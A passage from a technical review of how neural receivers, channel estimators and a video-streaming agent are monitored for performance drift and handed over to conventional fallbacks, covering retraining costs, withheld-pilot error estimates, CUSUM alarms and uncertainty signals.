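and sorts the probabilities into ten equal bins. The outer bins, below 0.1 and above 0.9, hold the confident decisions. The comparator counts the bits in the eight bins between them, and calls for retraining if DeepRx has more of these uncertain bits than the conventional receiver.

The rule comes from the simulated data, in which the receiver with more uncertain bits usually made more errors. In one test set, at 20 m/s and 20 decibels, 680,000 of DeepRx's 4.5 million bits were uncertain, compared with 6,000 of the conventional receiver's, and DeepRx had the higher error rate. The comparator doesn't need the true bits or a decoder.

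Soltani and colleagues report timely retraining for 86% of inputs in the channel profile tests, 93.3% in the speed tests and 94.8% in the delay spread tests. These figures actually count correct decisions of both kinds, to retrain or not to retrain. Each decision used a single frame of 36,000 bits, and was correct if it matched which receiver had really made more errors in that frame. The averages include familiar conditions, where DeepRx is nearly always better and the decision is easy:

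| Test condition | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Profiles D and E | 99% |
| Profiles A, B and C | 77–78% |
| 0–4 m/s | 96–98% |
| 20 m/s | 75% |
| 10–80 ns | 99% |
| 200 ns | 95% |
| 400 ns | 82% |

In the channel profile tests, DeepRx was worse on only three of the five profiles, and on those only at the four highest of the 11 signal-to-noise ratios. If individual frames followed these averages, never retraining would have been the right choice about 78% of the time. The comparator was right 86% of the time, a modest improvement.

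### The cost of monitoring and of retraining

One run of the monitor takes 1.193 billion arithmetic operations (GFLOPs). Training DeepRx on one frame takes 4.003. Soltani and colleagues assume that an update in the field needs at least 300 frames and five passes over them, so one retraining costs

300 × 5 × 4.003 ≈ 6,005 GFLOPs.

One retraining takes about as much computation as 5,000 runs of the monitor. Each run covers 30 milliseconds, so the monitor uses that much computation every 150 seconds. For an operator who would otherwise retrain every three seconds, running the monitor takes 2% of the computation that retraining would. An operator who would otherwise retrain every ten minutes saves no computation by monitoring.

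The break-even point moves further once VERITAS has to retrain as well. The monitor uses about 40 GFLOPs per second. If harmful changes occur every five minutes, the retraining they require adds 20, for a total of 60. Retraining every 100 seconds on a fixed schedule uses the same amount of compute. The monitoring network must also learn the new condition after each retraining, and the published comparison leaves out the compute this takes.

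Retraining takes airtime as well as computation, because it needs frames whose transmitted bits the receiver already knows. Sending 300 of these frames takes three seconds, during which the link carries no new user data. Retraining every 150 seconds would use 2% of the airtime, and retraining every three seconds would use all of it. This lost airtime is a stronger reason to avoid unnecessary retraining than the computation is.

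False alarms can cause unnecessary retraining too. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 5% of its 33 inputs per second, and the comparator then misjudges 1% of the frames it receives. If each retraining decision relied on one frame and the errors were random, DeepRx would retrain unnecessarily about once a minute. Requiring the same result from several frames before retraining would prevent most of these false triggers.

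The published operation counts also raise doubts about the order of the stages. For three frames, the conventional receiver and the comparator together take 0.009 GFLOPs, less than 1% of what the monitor takes. By this count, leaving them on permanently and dropping the monitor would take far less computation. However, operation counts do not translate directly into time. In *When Does a Neural Receiver Help?*, Elnashar (2026) timed a public version of DeepRx with a conventional receiver beside it. The conventional receiver and a simple comparison added about 4 milliseconds to DeepRx's 81 on a workstation processor, but 13 milliseconds to its 33 on a graphics card. Both setups took far longer than the simulated 1-millisecond slots.

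### When the neural receiver is confidently wrong

The comparator relies on each receiver's own confidence, so a wrong bit that was given a probability of 0.99 lands in an outer bin and counts as certain. Suppose the conventional receiver has 900 uncertain bits in a frame and gets 400 bits wrong, while DeepRx has 500 uncertain bits but gets 2,000 wrong, most of them with high confidence. The comparator would not signal a need to retrain, because DeepRx has fewer uncertain bits.

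The VERITAS experiments include a mild case of this. At 20 m/s and 6 decibels, DeepRx made about 1.4 more errors per 100 bits than the conventional receiver, and the comparator got every frame wrong. Soltani and colleagues explain that mistakes occur mostly where the two error rates are close, so they have little effect. But random mistakes near a tie would leave about half the decisions correct. Getting none correct means that DeepRx was consistently more confident while making more errors, and averaging over more frames would not correct that bias. Without line of sight, at 14 decibels, only 31% to 35% of decisions were correct, which suggests the same bias.

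When DeepRx failed more severely in these experiments, it usually became less confident, and the comparator worked. The experiments do not include a shift under which DeepRx fails badly but stays confident. They vary three channel properties and leave out interference, hardware faults and changes in the pilot layout.

Other simulations show that a change in the channel can make a neural receiver overconfident. *Learning During Detection* (Obeed and Jian, 2026) measured the calibration of a different neural receiver when the delay spread rose from 40–50 ns to 450–500 ns. The receiver's expected calibration error grew 23-fold, from 0.0014 to 0.0327, and its LLRs became about 50% too large. Retraining reduced the error to 0.0012. A comparator like the one in VERITAS would therefore be biased towards the neural receiver after such a channel change, which is when the comparator is needed.

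Elnashar found a severe failure when he tested the public version of DeepRx on slots with three pilot symbols. The 5G standard allows three, but the model had been trained on slots with one or two. DeepRx decoded no blocks at any signal-to-noise ratio from 4 decibels up, while the conventional receiver decoded every block at 8 decibels. DeepRx's LLRs still looked normal. At high signal-to-noise ratios, about 7% of its bits were wrong even though their LLRs implied odds of more than 4 to 1 that they were right.

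He tried two rules for choosing between the receivers in each slot. The first used only the bits on which they disagreed, and chose DeepRx if it was relatively more confident about most of them. This rule partly failed because DeepRx's confident errors sometimes led to it being chosen. The second rule didn't use confidence, and fell back to the conventional receiver if more than 5% of the bits differed. It did so in 95% of slots and matched the conventional receiver's performance. VERITAS's count of uncertain bits uses the same kind of information as the rule that partly failed, but it is a different rule and nobody has tested it on this failure.

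Disagreement can also mislead, because it does not show which receiver is wrong. At a Doppler shift of 500 hertz, equivalent to a user moving at about 150 km/h, the conventional receiver could no longer track the channel, but DeepRx could. The disagreement rule fell back to the conventional receiver in 60% of slots and failed as a result, while the confidence rule kept DeepRx and performed almost as well as DeepRx alone. No single disagreement threshold worked in both cases.

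A detector like VERITAS's monitor might tell the two cases apart, because the fast-moving user was within DeepRx's training range and the pilot layout was not. When the receivers disagree, a network could therefore keep DeepRx if conditions are familiar and otherwise fall back to the conventional receiver. Neither study tested this. The receiver needs the pilot layout anyway, so it could catch this particular failure by checking the layout against a list of those used in training. Training can also remove the problem. Honkala and colleagues reported success with a single network trained on all the pilot layouts in the 5G standard.

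Other designs don't use the receivers' confidence estimates. Obeed and Jian's 2025 system has a small neural network that uses the pilots to choose a receiver for each block. They trained it on examples labelled with the receiver that had made fewer errors, and some of these examples came from deliberately unusual channels. On a random mix of 18 simulated channel types, the combined system did at least as well as the better of the two receivers. Because the network learns about failures from simulated examples, it could miss a kind of failure that those examples don't resemble.

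Pilots, the transmitted symbols that the receiver already knows, allow a more direct check. In *Asynchronous Online Adaptation via Modular Drift Detection for Deep Receivers*, Uzlaner, Raviv and colleagues (2024) retrained other neural receivers only when their errors on pilots rose. In a single-antenna simulation of 100 blocks, this took about nine retrainings instead of 100, with almost the same error rate. A test that used only the received signal performed worse for one of the two receivers. They also proposed a test based on the probability that the receiver assigns to the pilot that was sent. This probability falls when the receiver is confidently wrong, so the test can expose such mistakes. DeepRx, however, receives the pilots as part of its input, so its accuracy on them reveals little unless the receiver withholds some of them from the network.

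## Measuring a channel estimator's error with withheld pilots

Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*, withhold some pilots from a neural network to monitor how well it estimates the channel across a whole slot. The monitor compares the model's output with the withheld measurements to calculate the size of the error. Unlike VERITAS, it does not use the model's own confidence, so high confidence in a wrong estimate does not lower the measured error.

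The monitored model is a *foundation model*, one pretrained on a broad range of channels before being fine-tuned for one task. It is small, with 0.75 million weights. During pretraining it learned to fill in missing parts of its input, so it can work without some of the pilots. The researchers fine-tuned it on two standard channel profiles, A and B, and froze its weights. The conventional alternative is a linear minimum mean-square error (LMMSE) estimator, which interpolates between pilots using the noise level and channel statistics tracked from earlier pilots. All the experiments are simulations.

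### Subtracting the noise

The simulated base station has 32 antennas and receives 48 pilots in each slot of half a millisecond. The model processes every monitored slot twice. One pass uses all 48 pilots, and the receiver uses its output. The other uses only 36, and the monitor compares its output with the 12 withheld pilots. Monitoring therefore requires extra computation but no extra pilots.

The estimate of the error is

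S = (1/nM) Σ ‖ĥ_p − h̃_p‖² − σ̂²,

where the sum runs over the n withheld pilots and M is the number of antennas. For each withheld pilot p, ĥ_p is the model's reconstruction of the channel and h̃_p is the noisy measurement. The last term, σ̂², is the noise variance, which the receiver estimates from parts of the signal where nobody transmits.

To see why this works, write the measurement as the true channel plus noise v, and the reconstruction as the true channel plus an error e. Their squared difference on one antenna is

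|e − v|² = |e|² − 2 Re(e*v) + |v|².

The model never received this pilot, so its error cannot depend on the pilot's noise, and the middle term averages to zero. The last term averages to the noise variance. Subtracting the noise variance leaves the mean squared error, so S is unbiased as long as the noise estimate is.

This argument fails for pilots that the estimator has used. An estimator that returned its noisy measurements unchanged would match them perfectly and still be wrong about the channel. When Darabi and colleagues scored LMMSE and the model on pilots that both had received, LMMSE looked better in 129 of 130 test conditions, although the model was actually better in 40.

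The principle comes from image processing. *Noise2Self* (Batson and Royer, 2019) uses it to choose the radius of a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood leaves out the central pixel, the difference between the filtered and the noisy image equals the true error plus the noise variance, so it is smallest at the best radius. Including the pixel would make the difference only grow with the radius, so the smallest radius would always look best.

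In a radio receiver, the noise can be much larger than the estimator's error. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.5 decibels, the noise variance is 0.89 on a scale where the channel's average power is 1, while a good estimate has a squared error of about 0.04. S is then the small difference between 0.93 and 0.89. For a single slot, noise alone gives S a standard deviation of about 0.066, which is larger than the squared error. Averaging over 20 slots, or 10 milliseconds, reduces the standard deviation to about 0.015.

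A wrong noise estimate also matters more when the channel estimator's error is small. If the noise estimate is 1 decibel too low, 18% of the noise remains in S, which is over four times the estimator's error in this example. In the simulations, such a mistake raised the smallest detectable increase in error from a factor of about 1.2 to 2.0, and large overestimates prevented detection altogether.

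S also measures a slightly different error from the one that matters to the receiver. It measures the error at the 12 withheld pilots when the model has the other 36, but the receiver uses all 48 and needs the channel at the data symbols. Withholding the 12 pilots changed the model's output only slightly, with a mean squared change that was typically about 3% of the mean squared error. The difference between pilot and data positions cannot be checked at run time, because the bound on it contains a constant that can be determined only from true channels.

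### Why noise cancels in a comparison

To choose between two estimators A and B, the monitor scores both on the same withheld pilots and subtracts one score from the other:

|e_A − v|² − |e_B − v|² = |e_A|² − |e_B|² − 2 Re((e_A − e_B)*v).

The noise power |v|² appears in both scores and cancels, so the receiver doesn't need to know the noise variance. The remaining noise term averages to zero and is small when the two estimators nearly agree.

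Suppose the estimators have squared errors of 0.04 and 0.08 and their errors are unrelated. Over a 20-slot window with the same noise as before, the measured difference has a standard deviation of about 0.005 if both estimators are tested on the same withheld pilots, and about 0.015 if each has its own set. Choosing the better estimator is therefore easier than measuring either one's error.

### An alarm that adds up small increases

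A single high value of S may be chance, but several in a row suggest that the model has become worse. The *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total of the excess:

G_t = max(0, G_{t−1} + S_t − μ₀ − δ/2).

Here μ₀ is the average of S under normal conditions and δ is the smallest increase worth detecting. The alarm goes off when G exceeds a threshold h. Under normal conditions G tends to fall, and the maximum keeps it from going below zero. G tends to rise after a large enough increase in error.

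Take a normal error of 0.040 and a δ of 0.020, so that each window adds S − 0.050. In this made-up run, the model's error doubles from window 4 on, and the threshold is 0.075:

| Window | S | Added to the sum | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.045 | −0.005 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.062 | +0.012 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.038 | −0.012 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.071 | +0.021 | 0.021 |
| 5 | 0.085 | +0.035 | 0.056 |
| 6 | 0.078 | +0.028 | 0.084 (alarm) |

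The high value in window 2 has no lasting effect, and the alarm comes in the third window with the higher error.

A lower threshold gives faster detection but more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with data whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, which is too little to see in a plot. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects the change 60 observations after it occurs. A threshold of 1 would detect it sooner but causes a false alarm at observation 112.

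Darabi and colleagues set the threshold at

h = ln(N) / ω,

where N is the desired average number of windows before a false alarm, and ω is smaller the more S fluctuates. If only receiver noise made S fluctuate, ω would be roughly δ divided by the variance of S. For the example above, this gives the threshold of 0.075 when N is 1,000. Because of the logarithm, making false alarms ten times rarer, from one in 100 windows to one in 1,000, raises the threshold by only half.

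### How often the alarm is false

The researchers tested the threshold in 135 settings, covering three signal-to-noise ratios, three numbers of withheld pilots and three targets for N, with five runs of each combination. They calibrated the detector on 100 windows of normal data each time. The time to a false alarm met the target in 113 of the 135 settings.

Failures were more common when the signal was strong. All 45 settings at −5 decibels met the target, but only 26 of the 45 at 15 decibels did. With a weak signal, S fluctuates mainly because of receiver noise, whose distribution is known. With a strong signal, 92% to 98% of the variance came from the model's error, which is occasionally much larger than usual. These large values occur more often than a threshold based on the variance allows for, and in the worst setting, false alarms were five times as frequent as intended.

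*Tail-aware calibration* estimates ω from the observed distribution of S, including its large values, and allows for the small number of calibration windows. This raised the number of settings that met the target to 128 of 135. All seven failures were in one run, in which the calibration windows had an unusually low average error. With 200 calibration windows, all 135 settings met the target, compared with 123 for the original threshold. However, detection took longer, typically by 22% in the run where the researchers measured the delay.

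These targets are modest for a real network, because they allowed a false alarm every 50, 100 or 200 windows on average, and 200 windows of 10 milliseconds last only two seconds. One false alarm per hour would mean a target of 360,000 windows. By the formula, this needs a threshold only about 2.4 times as high as for 200 windows, but 200 calibration windows contain little information about events that rare. Each simulated window also came from a new user at a random position. A real user stays for many windows, so one bad position could raise the error in all of them, and the experiment did not test this.

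A CUSUM test eventually gives a false alarm even if nothing changes. Zhang and colleagues limit the probability of ever giving one, however long the monitor runs. In a simulated uplink with 16 antennas, their monitor measured a decoder's errors on one extra pilot per block and combined this with the decoder's confidence on 32 data symbols. It detected a harmful drift in the signal's direction earlier, on average, than a monitor that used only the extra pilots. The guarantee assumes nothing about how the channel changes, but it covers only the average error since deployment. The method also needs extra pilots that the receiver can't use for channel estimation, while withholding existing pilots avoids this need.

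### Measured error against novelty

Other monitors check whether the input or the model's internal activity looks unusual. *Cognitive Digital Twins for Self-Aware Channel Estimation* (Ali, Nasir and da Costa, 2026) combines both checks. It uses a second neural network trained to compress and reconstruct normal pilot measurements. This network reconstructs unfamiliar measurements poorly, so a large reconstruction error indicates *input drift*. *Activation drift* measures how far the average outputs of the estimator's internal units have moved from their normal values. The system fine-tunes the estimator if either signal exceeds its threshold and replaces the estimator if either exceeds twice its threshold.

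An estimator has already fitted the pilots it received, so Ali and colleagues deliberately avoid comparing its output with them. Withholding pilots also avoids this problem, and it still measures error. In Ali and colleagues' tests, an estimator trained on a pedestrian channel was moved to two channels with faster users and longer echoes, and their system recovered much of the lost accuracy on both. Both changes were harmful, so the tests don't show how the system reacts to a harmless one.

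Darabi and colleagues included both kinds. They tested ten types of channel at 13 signal-to-noise ratios and compared the model's error with its error on profile A at the same signal-to-noise ratio. They counted a condition as harmful if the error was at least 1.5 times the profile A error, and benign if it was at most 1.2 times. They calibrated all the monitors to give false alarms in 5% of windows on profile A.

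| Monitor | Alarms in harmful windows | Alarms in benign windows |
|---|---|---|
| Error on withheld pilots | 82% | 9% |
| Activation drift | 58% | 34% |
| Input drift | 38% | 31% |

Novelty is a poor guide to the model's error. The model was never trained on profile E, but its error there was within 10% of its error on profile A. Activation drift still gave an alarm in 59% of the profile E windows. It also missed the increase in error when users on the familiar profile A moved at 60 km/h. Input drift gave an alarm in only 13% of windows when profile A had a long delay spread of 300 ns, even though this delay spread severely degraded the model's performance.

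Averaging over five windows helped only the monitor that measured error. Its alarm rate rose to 96% in harmful conditions and fell to 8% in benign ones. In benign conditions, the alarm rates of the activation-drift and input-drift monitors rose to 60% and 53%. Averaging removes random noise, so these monitors detected new channels more reliably, including harmless ones.

### Choosing an estimator

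In the same 130 conditions, the model had the lower error in 40 and LMMSE in 90. The paired comparison on withheld pilots correctly identified the better estimator in 124. In the other six, the two estimators' errors were within 0.9 decibels of each other, so the wrong choice increased the error only slightly.

Rules based on the model's training data would have done badly. On profile A, which the researchers used for fine-tuning, the model was 13.1 decibels worse than LMMSE at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels. On profile E, which was new to it, the model was up to 6.1 decibels better. The model's training helps most when the signal is weak. As the signal gets stronger, the model's error stops improving while LMMSE's continues to fall.

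The selector uses the results from one window to choose the estimator for the next. The researchers tested this on four schedules: abrupt channel changes, changes in signal strength, a gradual channel change, and a simulated street with a moving obstacle. After an abrupt change, the selector usually switched to the better estimator within one window. Selection lowered the error by 2.4 to 4.1 decibels, or roughly 40% to 60%, compared with always using the frozen model.

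However, the frozen model is a weak baseline. On the schedule with abrupt changes, always using LMMSE gave an error of about −13.4 decibels relative to the channel's power. Selection improved this by only about half a decibel, so most of the reported gain came from having a good fallback.

### Less channel error but more failed blocks

A better channel estimate should help the receiver decode data, but selection had the opposite effect. The table gives the share of data blocks that the receiver failed to decode, as a range over five runs:

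| Estimator | Abrupt changes | Signal strength | Gradual change | Street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 76–83% | 30–33% | 84–88% | 73–78% |
| LMMSE | 16–17% | 20–23% | 18–23% | 44–46% |
| Selected by total error | 33–39% | 30–32% | 32–40% | 56–62% |
| Selected by directional error | 19–20% | 21–25% | 19–25% | 45–46% |

The direction of the errors causes this. The receiver combines the signals from its 32 antennas into one value per symbol, treating the channel estimate as exact. The channel at one pilot is a list of 32 numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in 32-dimensional space. An error along the arrow changes the size or phase of the recovered symbol, so the receiver may mistake it for another, while an error at right angles does much less harm.

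On profile A at 0.5 decibels, the model's total squared error was about half that of LMMSE, but 58% of it lay along the true channel, compared with 9% for LMMSE. If the total errors were 0.04 for the model and 0.08 for LMMSE, for example, the model's harmful error along the true channel would be 0.023, about three times the 0.007 for LMMSE.

Darabi and colleagues therefore defined a second statistic that measures only the error in the direction that matters for combining:

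S_dir = (1/n) Σ (|u_pᴴ(ĥ_p − h̃_p)|² − σ̂²) / ‖ĥ_p‖².

Here u_p is the estimated channel scaled to length 1, and multiplying the difference by it keeps only the part that lies along the estimate. Noise subtraction works as before. But the two estimators' estimates point in slightly different directions, so the noise no longer cancels when the monitor compares the estimators, and the comparison again depends on the noise estimate.

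On the schedule with abrupt changes, selection by S_dir used the model in 5% to 7% of windows, compared with 47% to 49% for selection by total error. This removed most of the extra block errors, but selection by S_dir still did not beat LMMSE alone on any of the four schedules. There was little room for improvement, because even selection by the true harmful error in every window would have produced nearly as many block errors as LMMSE.

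The model is more useful when the signal is very weak. Between −10 and −5 decibels on profile A, it gave up to 50% more throughput than LMMSE. Selection by S_dir kept this advantage and stayed within 1.2% of the better estimator at every signal-to-noise ratio tested on that profile. On profile C with a long delay spread, selection by S_dir lost up to 11%, and more at the edge of coverage. Accurately measuring an error can still lead to bad decisions if that error is not the one that affects users.

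### When retraining is worth its cost

Switching to LMMSE takes one window, but retraining takes longer and pays off only if the new conditions last. Darabi and colleagues derive a break-even rule from the total loss over the life of those conditions. In its simplest form, the new conditions must last longer than

T = [C + τ(ℓ_wait − ℓ_new)] / (ℓ_old − ℓ_new)

windows. Here ℓ_old is the loss per window if the operator keeps the old model, ℓ_new the loss after retraining, and ℓ_wait the loss during the τ windows until the new model is ready. C is the cost of retraining in the same units as the loss.

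Suppose retraining would lower the loss from 0.20 to 0.10, takes 50 windows and costs 10, and the old model stays in use in the meantime. Then

T = (10 + 50 × 0.10) / 0.10 = 150.

The operator waits 50 windows before seeing any benefit, then needs another 100 windows at a gain of 0.10 per window to make up for the retraining. If conditions change again after 120 windows, retraining was a mistake even though the new model was better.

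If a conventional estimator with a loss of 0.15 takes over during the wait, the break-even point against keeping the old model falls to 125 windows. But the operator could also keep using this fallback instead of retraining. Compared with that option, retraining saves only 0.05 per window and the new conditions have to last 250 windows for it to break even, so retraining is less urgent when a good fallback is available.

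The operator rarely knows how long conditions will last, but the rule needs only an expected duration. *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) avoids forecasting the duration by comparing the cost of retraining with the expected loss from waiting one more period. The decision then depends heavily on the length of the period. With the numbers above, waiting one window loses only 0.10, far below the retraining cost of 10, so a rule applied window by window would never retrain. With periods of 150 windows, waiting loses 15 and the rule retrains. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) instead forecasts the model's future performance and minimises the combined cost of errors and retraining over a chosen horizon.

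### Updates that raised the error

All these rules are based on the assumption that an update improves the model, but in the withheld-pilot study updates usually did not. *Test-time training* continues to adjust a model's weights while the model is in use, here by reducing its error on withheld pilots. After 200 training steps, the channel error had risen in every run, by factors of 1.2 to 5.4.

The monitor limited the damage by testing each update before use. It compared the old and new versions on fresh withheld pilots and accepted the new one only if it was better by a set margin. It rejected 91 of 147 attempted updates. With this test and the fallback in place, test-time training made the system at most 0.4 decibels worse than selection alone.

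Other updates achieved little. The researchers also trained small sets of extra weights for particular channels without using true channel values. The four sets they tested did worse than the original model on the channels they were trained for. Periodic retraining lowered the error by at most 0.18 decibels. Averaged over the runs, the full system with every form of adaptation differed from simple selection by no more than 0.10 decibels.

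Test-time training worked much better in Cheng and Liao's *How Big Should a Wireless Foundation Model Be?* (2026), where five steps lowered the error of a 12-million-weight model by 7.2 decibels at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels. They adjusted only about 11% of the weights and reset them whenever the channel scenario changed. At signal-to-noise ratios below about 8 decibels, the adapted model did worse than simple interpolation between pilots because it adapted to the noise. Darabi and colleagues mostly worked at a ratio of 0.5 decibels and trained for 200 steps, so noise may explain much of the difference between the results. The models and channels also differed, and nobody has separated these causes.

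### Running the monitor in real time

In the proposed design for O-RAN, a dApp in the base station scores the estimators and selects one. An xApp runs the CUSUM test, and an rApp manages training. The base station sends out only five numbers (20 bytes) per window, so the monitor adds almost no traffic.

Fitting the computation into a slot is harder. On a four-core processor, the model took 5.2 milliseconds to estimate the channel for one slot and another 5.6 for the monitoring pass, but a slot lasts only half a millisecond. Darabi and colleagues calculate that a programmable chip could run both passes in about 0.05 milliseconds, assuming peak speed and no delays for moving data, but they did not test this on hardware. For a published model with 2.5 million weights, both passes would take 86% of the slot even under these assumptions. Monitoring only every fourth slot would reduce this to 54%,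 but a window of 20 monitored slots would then last 40 milliseconds instead of 10, so the fallback would come later.

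## A video streaming agent that hands over to a fixed rule

Some AI modules choose actions instead of estimating a quantity, and an action has no true value for a monitor to compare it with. If a video player picks a low picture quality, it may have prevented a freeze or wasted a fast connection, and nobody sees what the other choice would have led to. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether uncertainty could be used to decide when such a player should switch from its neural network to a simple rule. They compared three uncertainty signals and found that the results depended heavily on which one was used.

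### Choosing the quality of the next chunk

A streaming service cuts each video into chunks of a few seconds and stores every chunk at several bitrates. A higher bitrate gives a sharper picture but takes longer to download. The player downloads chunks ahead of time into a buffer, and playback freezes if the buffer runs empty. In *adaptive bitrate streaming*, the player picks a new bitrate before each download. Researchers score its choices by

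QoE = Σ R_n − μ Σ T_n − Σ |R_{n+1} − R_n|,

where QoE stands for quality of experience, R_n is the bitrate of chunk n and T_n is the time for which playback froze while that chunk downloaded. The last term penalises jumps in quality. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, use μ = 4.3 with bitrates in megabits per second. With that weight, four chunks at 3, 3, 1 and 1 Mbit/s and a half-second freeze score 8 − 2.15 − 2 = 3.85. Four chunks at a steady 2 Mbit/s without a freeze score 8.

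Pensieve, published in 2017, was the first system to train a neural network for this task with deep reinforcement learning, according to *Real Time MPC for Adaptive Video Streaming* (2026). It trains on recorded or simulated network speeds, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more probable. For each chunk, Pensieve outputs a probability for every available bitrate. A second network, needed for training, estimates the *value* of the current state, which is the expected total of future scores, with later scores counting less.

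The conventional alternative is a fixed rule based only on how full the buffer is. It sets a low bitrate when the buffer is nearly empty and a higher one as the buffer fills. The rule has no training data that could go out of date.

### Three signals of uncertainty

The first signal is the novelty of the network's state. A one-class support vector machine, a standard tool for out-of-distribution detection, learns a small region that contains most of the training data and labels everything outside it unfamiliar. At each step, the monitor computes the mean and standard deviation of the last ten download speeds. It gives the detector the latest k of these pairs, with k = 5 for data from real networks and k = 30 for artificial data, which fluctuate more. The detector does not receive the buffer level, so it cannot detect an unfamiliar buffer state that the agent's own choices have caused on a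 familiar network.

The second signal is disagreement about the action. Rotman and colleagues trained an ensemble of five agents that differed only in their random starting weights. If p_i is agent i's set of probabilities for the bitrates and p̄ the average, the disagreement is

U_π = Σ KL(p_i ‖ p̄),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Divided by the number of agents, this sum equals the epistemic term in the entropy calculation for ensembles.

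The third signal is disagreement about the value. Here there is only one agent, and five value networks predict its future score. The signal is the sum of their distances from their average,

U_V = Σ |V_i − V̄|.

For both ensembles, the monitor discards the two outputs farthest from the average and uses the other three. This limits the influence of a badly trained member, but it also removes the strongest disagreement.

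### When control passes to the rule

The monitor switches to the buffer-based rule only after several odd measurements in a row, because one alone should not trigger a fallback. With the novelty signal, the switch happens after the detector labels three consecutive steps unfamiliar, which is about 12 seconds of video with four-second chunks.

For the two ensembles, the monitor computes the variance of the disagreement over the last five steps. The rule takes over if it exceeds a threshold α for l consecutive steps. The test therefore responds to changes in disagreement, not its level. For example, disagreement values of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 have a variance of about 0.10. Five values of 0.9 have a variance of zero, so they don't trigger the rule even though the ensemble disagrees more on average.

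A low threshold loses Pensieve's advantage in familiar conditions, and a high one keeps Pensieve running for too long when conditions change. To compare the signals fairly, Rotman and colleagues fixed the novelty detector's settings, measured its score on the training distribution, and chose α and l so that the ensembles reached the same score there. The comparison covers one trade-off between performance and risk, and the signals could rank differently at another.

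### What the hand-over costs when nothing is wrong

The researchers used six sets of network speeds: 3G measurements from Norway, 4G measurements from Belgium and four artificial sets drawn from standard probability distributions. They used 70% of each real data set for training and 30% for testing. The test video had 240 chunks at six bitrates.

When the training and test data came from the same set, Pensieve scored higher than the buffer-based rule in all six cases. Adding any of the three monitors lowered Pensieve's score, though it stayed above the rule's. The loss comes from false alarms, since even a familiar network has unusual stretches. Rotman and colleagues do not describe a way for Pensieve to regain control. If it never does, a false alarm at chunk 20 means losing Pensieve's advantage for the remaining 220 chunks.

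The computing cost differs far more between the signals:

| Signal | Training time | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Under 8 seconds | 0.5 ms |
| Disagreement about actions | About 8 hours per agent | 3 ms |
| Disagreement about values | About 4 hours per value network | 4 ms |

A player chooses a bitrate only every few seconds, so all three are fast enough.

### Results when conditions change

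Training on one set and testing on another gave 30 mismatched pairs. Pensieve usually scored lower than the buffer-based rule on these pairs, and sometimes lower than a player that chose bitrates at random. The researchers scaled all results so that random choice scores 0 and the rule scores 1.

All three monitors improved Pensieve's worst, mean and median scores, but they ranked differently on each measure:

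| Signal | Worst pair | Mean | Median | Best pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Best of the three | Best of the three | Similar to value disagreement | Lower than value disagreement |
| Disagreement about values | Lower than novelty | Lower than novelty | Similar to novelty | Best of the three |
| Disagreement about actions | Far below the others | Below random choice | Slightly the best | Similar to novelty |

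Disagreement about actions had the best median and the worst mean because a few failures can outweigh many good scores in the mean on this scale. If a player scores 1 on 29 pairs and −40 on the 30th, its median is 1 and its mean is −0.37. The worst case matters more here than the median because a monitor that usually works but occasionally misses a disastrous shift is a poor safeguard.

The 30 pairs do not closely resemble changes in a real network. Only two go from one real network to another. The other 28 involve artificial data in which each speed is independent of the one before, whereas a real connection's speed usually persists for a while. The change in conditions was also present from the first chunk, so the results do not show how quickly a monitor reacts to a change during a video.

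### Good agents that disagree and new conditions that do no harm

Rotman and colleagues suspect that the agents disagreed because they had learned different but equally good strategies. When the connection slows down, for example, one agent might lower the quality at once to protect the buffer, while another uses up some of the buffer first, and both could earn the same score. Such agents disagree even in familiar conditions, so calibration sets a high threshold to avoid false alarms. A real problem then has to cause even more disagreement to exceed it.

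The value networks avoid this problem because they all estimate the value of the same agent. Rotman and colleagues add in their conference slides that even agents with different good strategies should have similar values. But low disagreement does not mean that the value is high. If all five networks correctly predict that the agent is about to do badly, their predictions are close and the monitor leaves the agent in control.

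The novelty signal has the opposite weakness. If a connection is much faster than any in the training data, Pensieve may correctly choose the highest bitrate for every chunk, but the detector still flags the network as unfamiliar and the more cautious rule takes over. Value disagreement can leave Pensieve running in such cases, and Rotman and colleagues give this as the reason for that signal's better best-case score. The novelty signal had the best average and worst-case scores because Pensieve handled most of the unfamiliar conditions badly. With an agent that generalised better, many of the novelty signal's alarms would be unnecessary, as with the novelty monitors for channel estimators.

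### Rejecting single predictions in computer systems

Gohil, Stojkovic and colleagues (2026), in *When Machine Learning Isn’t Sure*, applied the same idea to data centres. In their framework, an estimator computes the uncertainty of each prediction, and the system ignores the prediction and uses a fallback if the uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Unlike the streaming monitor, it decides separately for each prediction, so the model returns to use as soon as its uncertainty falls. They tested the framework on three tasks:

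| Task | Time available | Preferred signal | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict how much memory bandwidth a server design needs | Minutes | Spread of a Bayesian neural network | Simulation or an engineer's judgement |
| Divide processors among the parts of an online service | Milliseconds | Width of a conformal prediction interval | Rule based on processor use |
| Choose a storage drive for each request | Microseconds | Distance from the training data | Send the request to both drives |

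The server study used 1.2 million measurements from Google's data centres. Six conventional models had average errors of 7% to 9% on the four server types in their training data, but 56% to 94% on a fifth type, Amber. A Bayesian network also failed on Amber, with an error of 48%, but its uncertainty rose from 1.2 to 15.6 gigabytes per second.

A second test, with training data from only two server types, shows whether the signal can tell harmful shifts from benign ones:

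| Server type | In training data | Average error | Uncertainty (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartz and Topaz | Yes | 8.0% | 1.0 |
| Jade | No | 12.8% | 1.9 |
| Opal | No | 11.8% | 3.4 |
| Amber | No | 56.0% | 15.0 |

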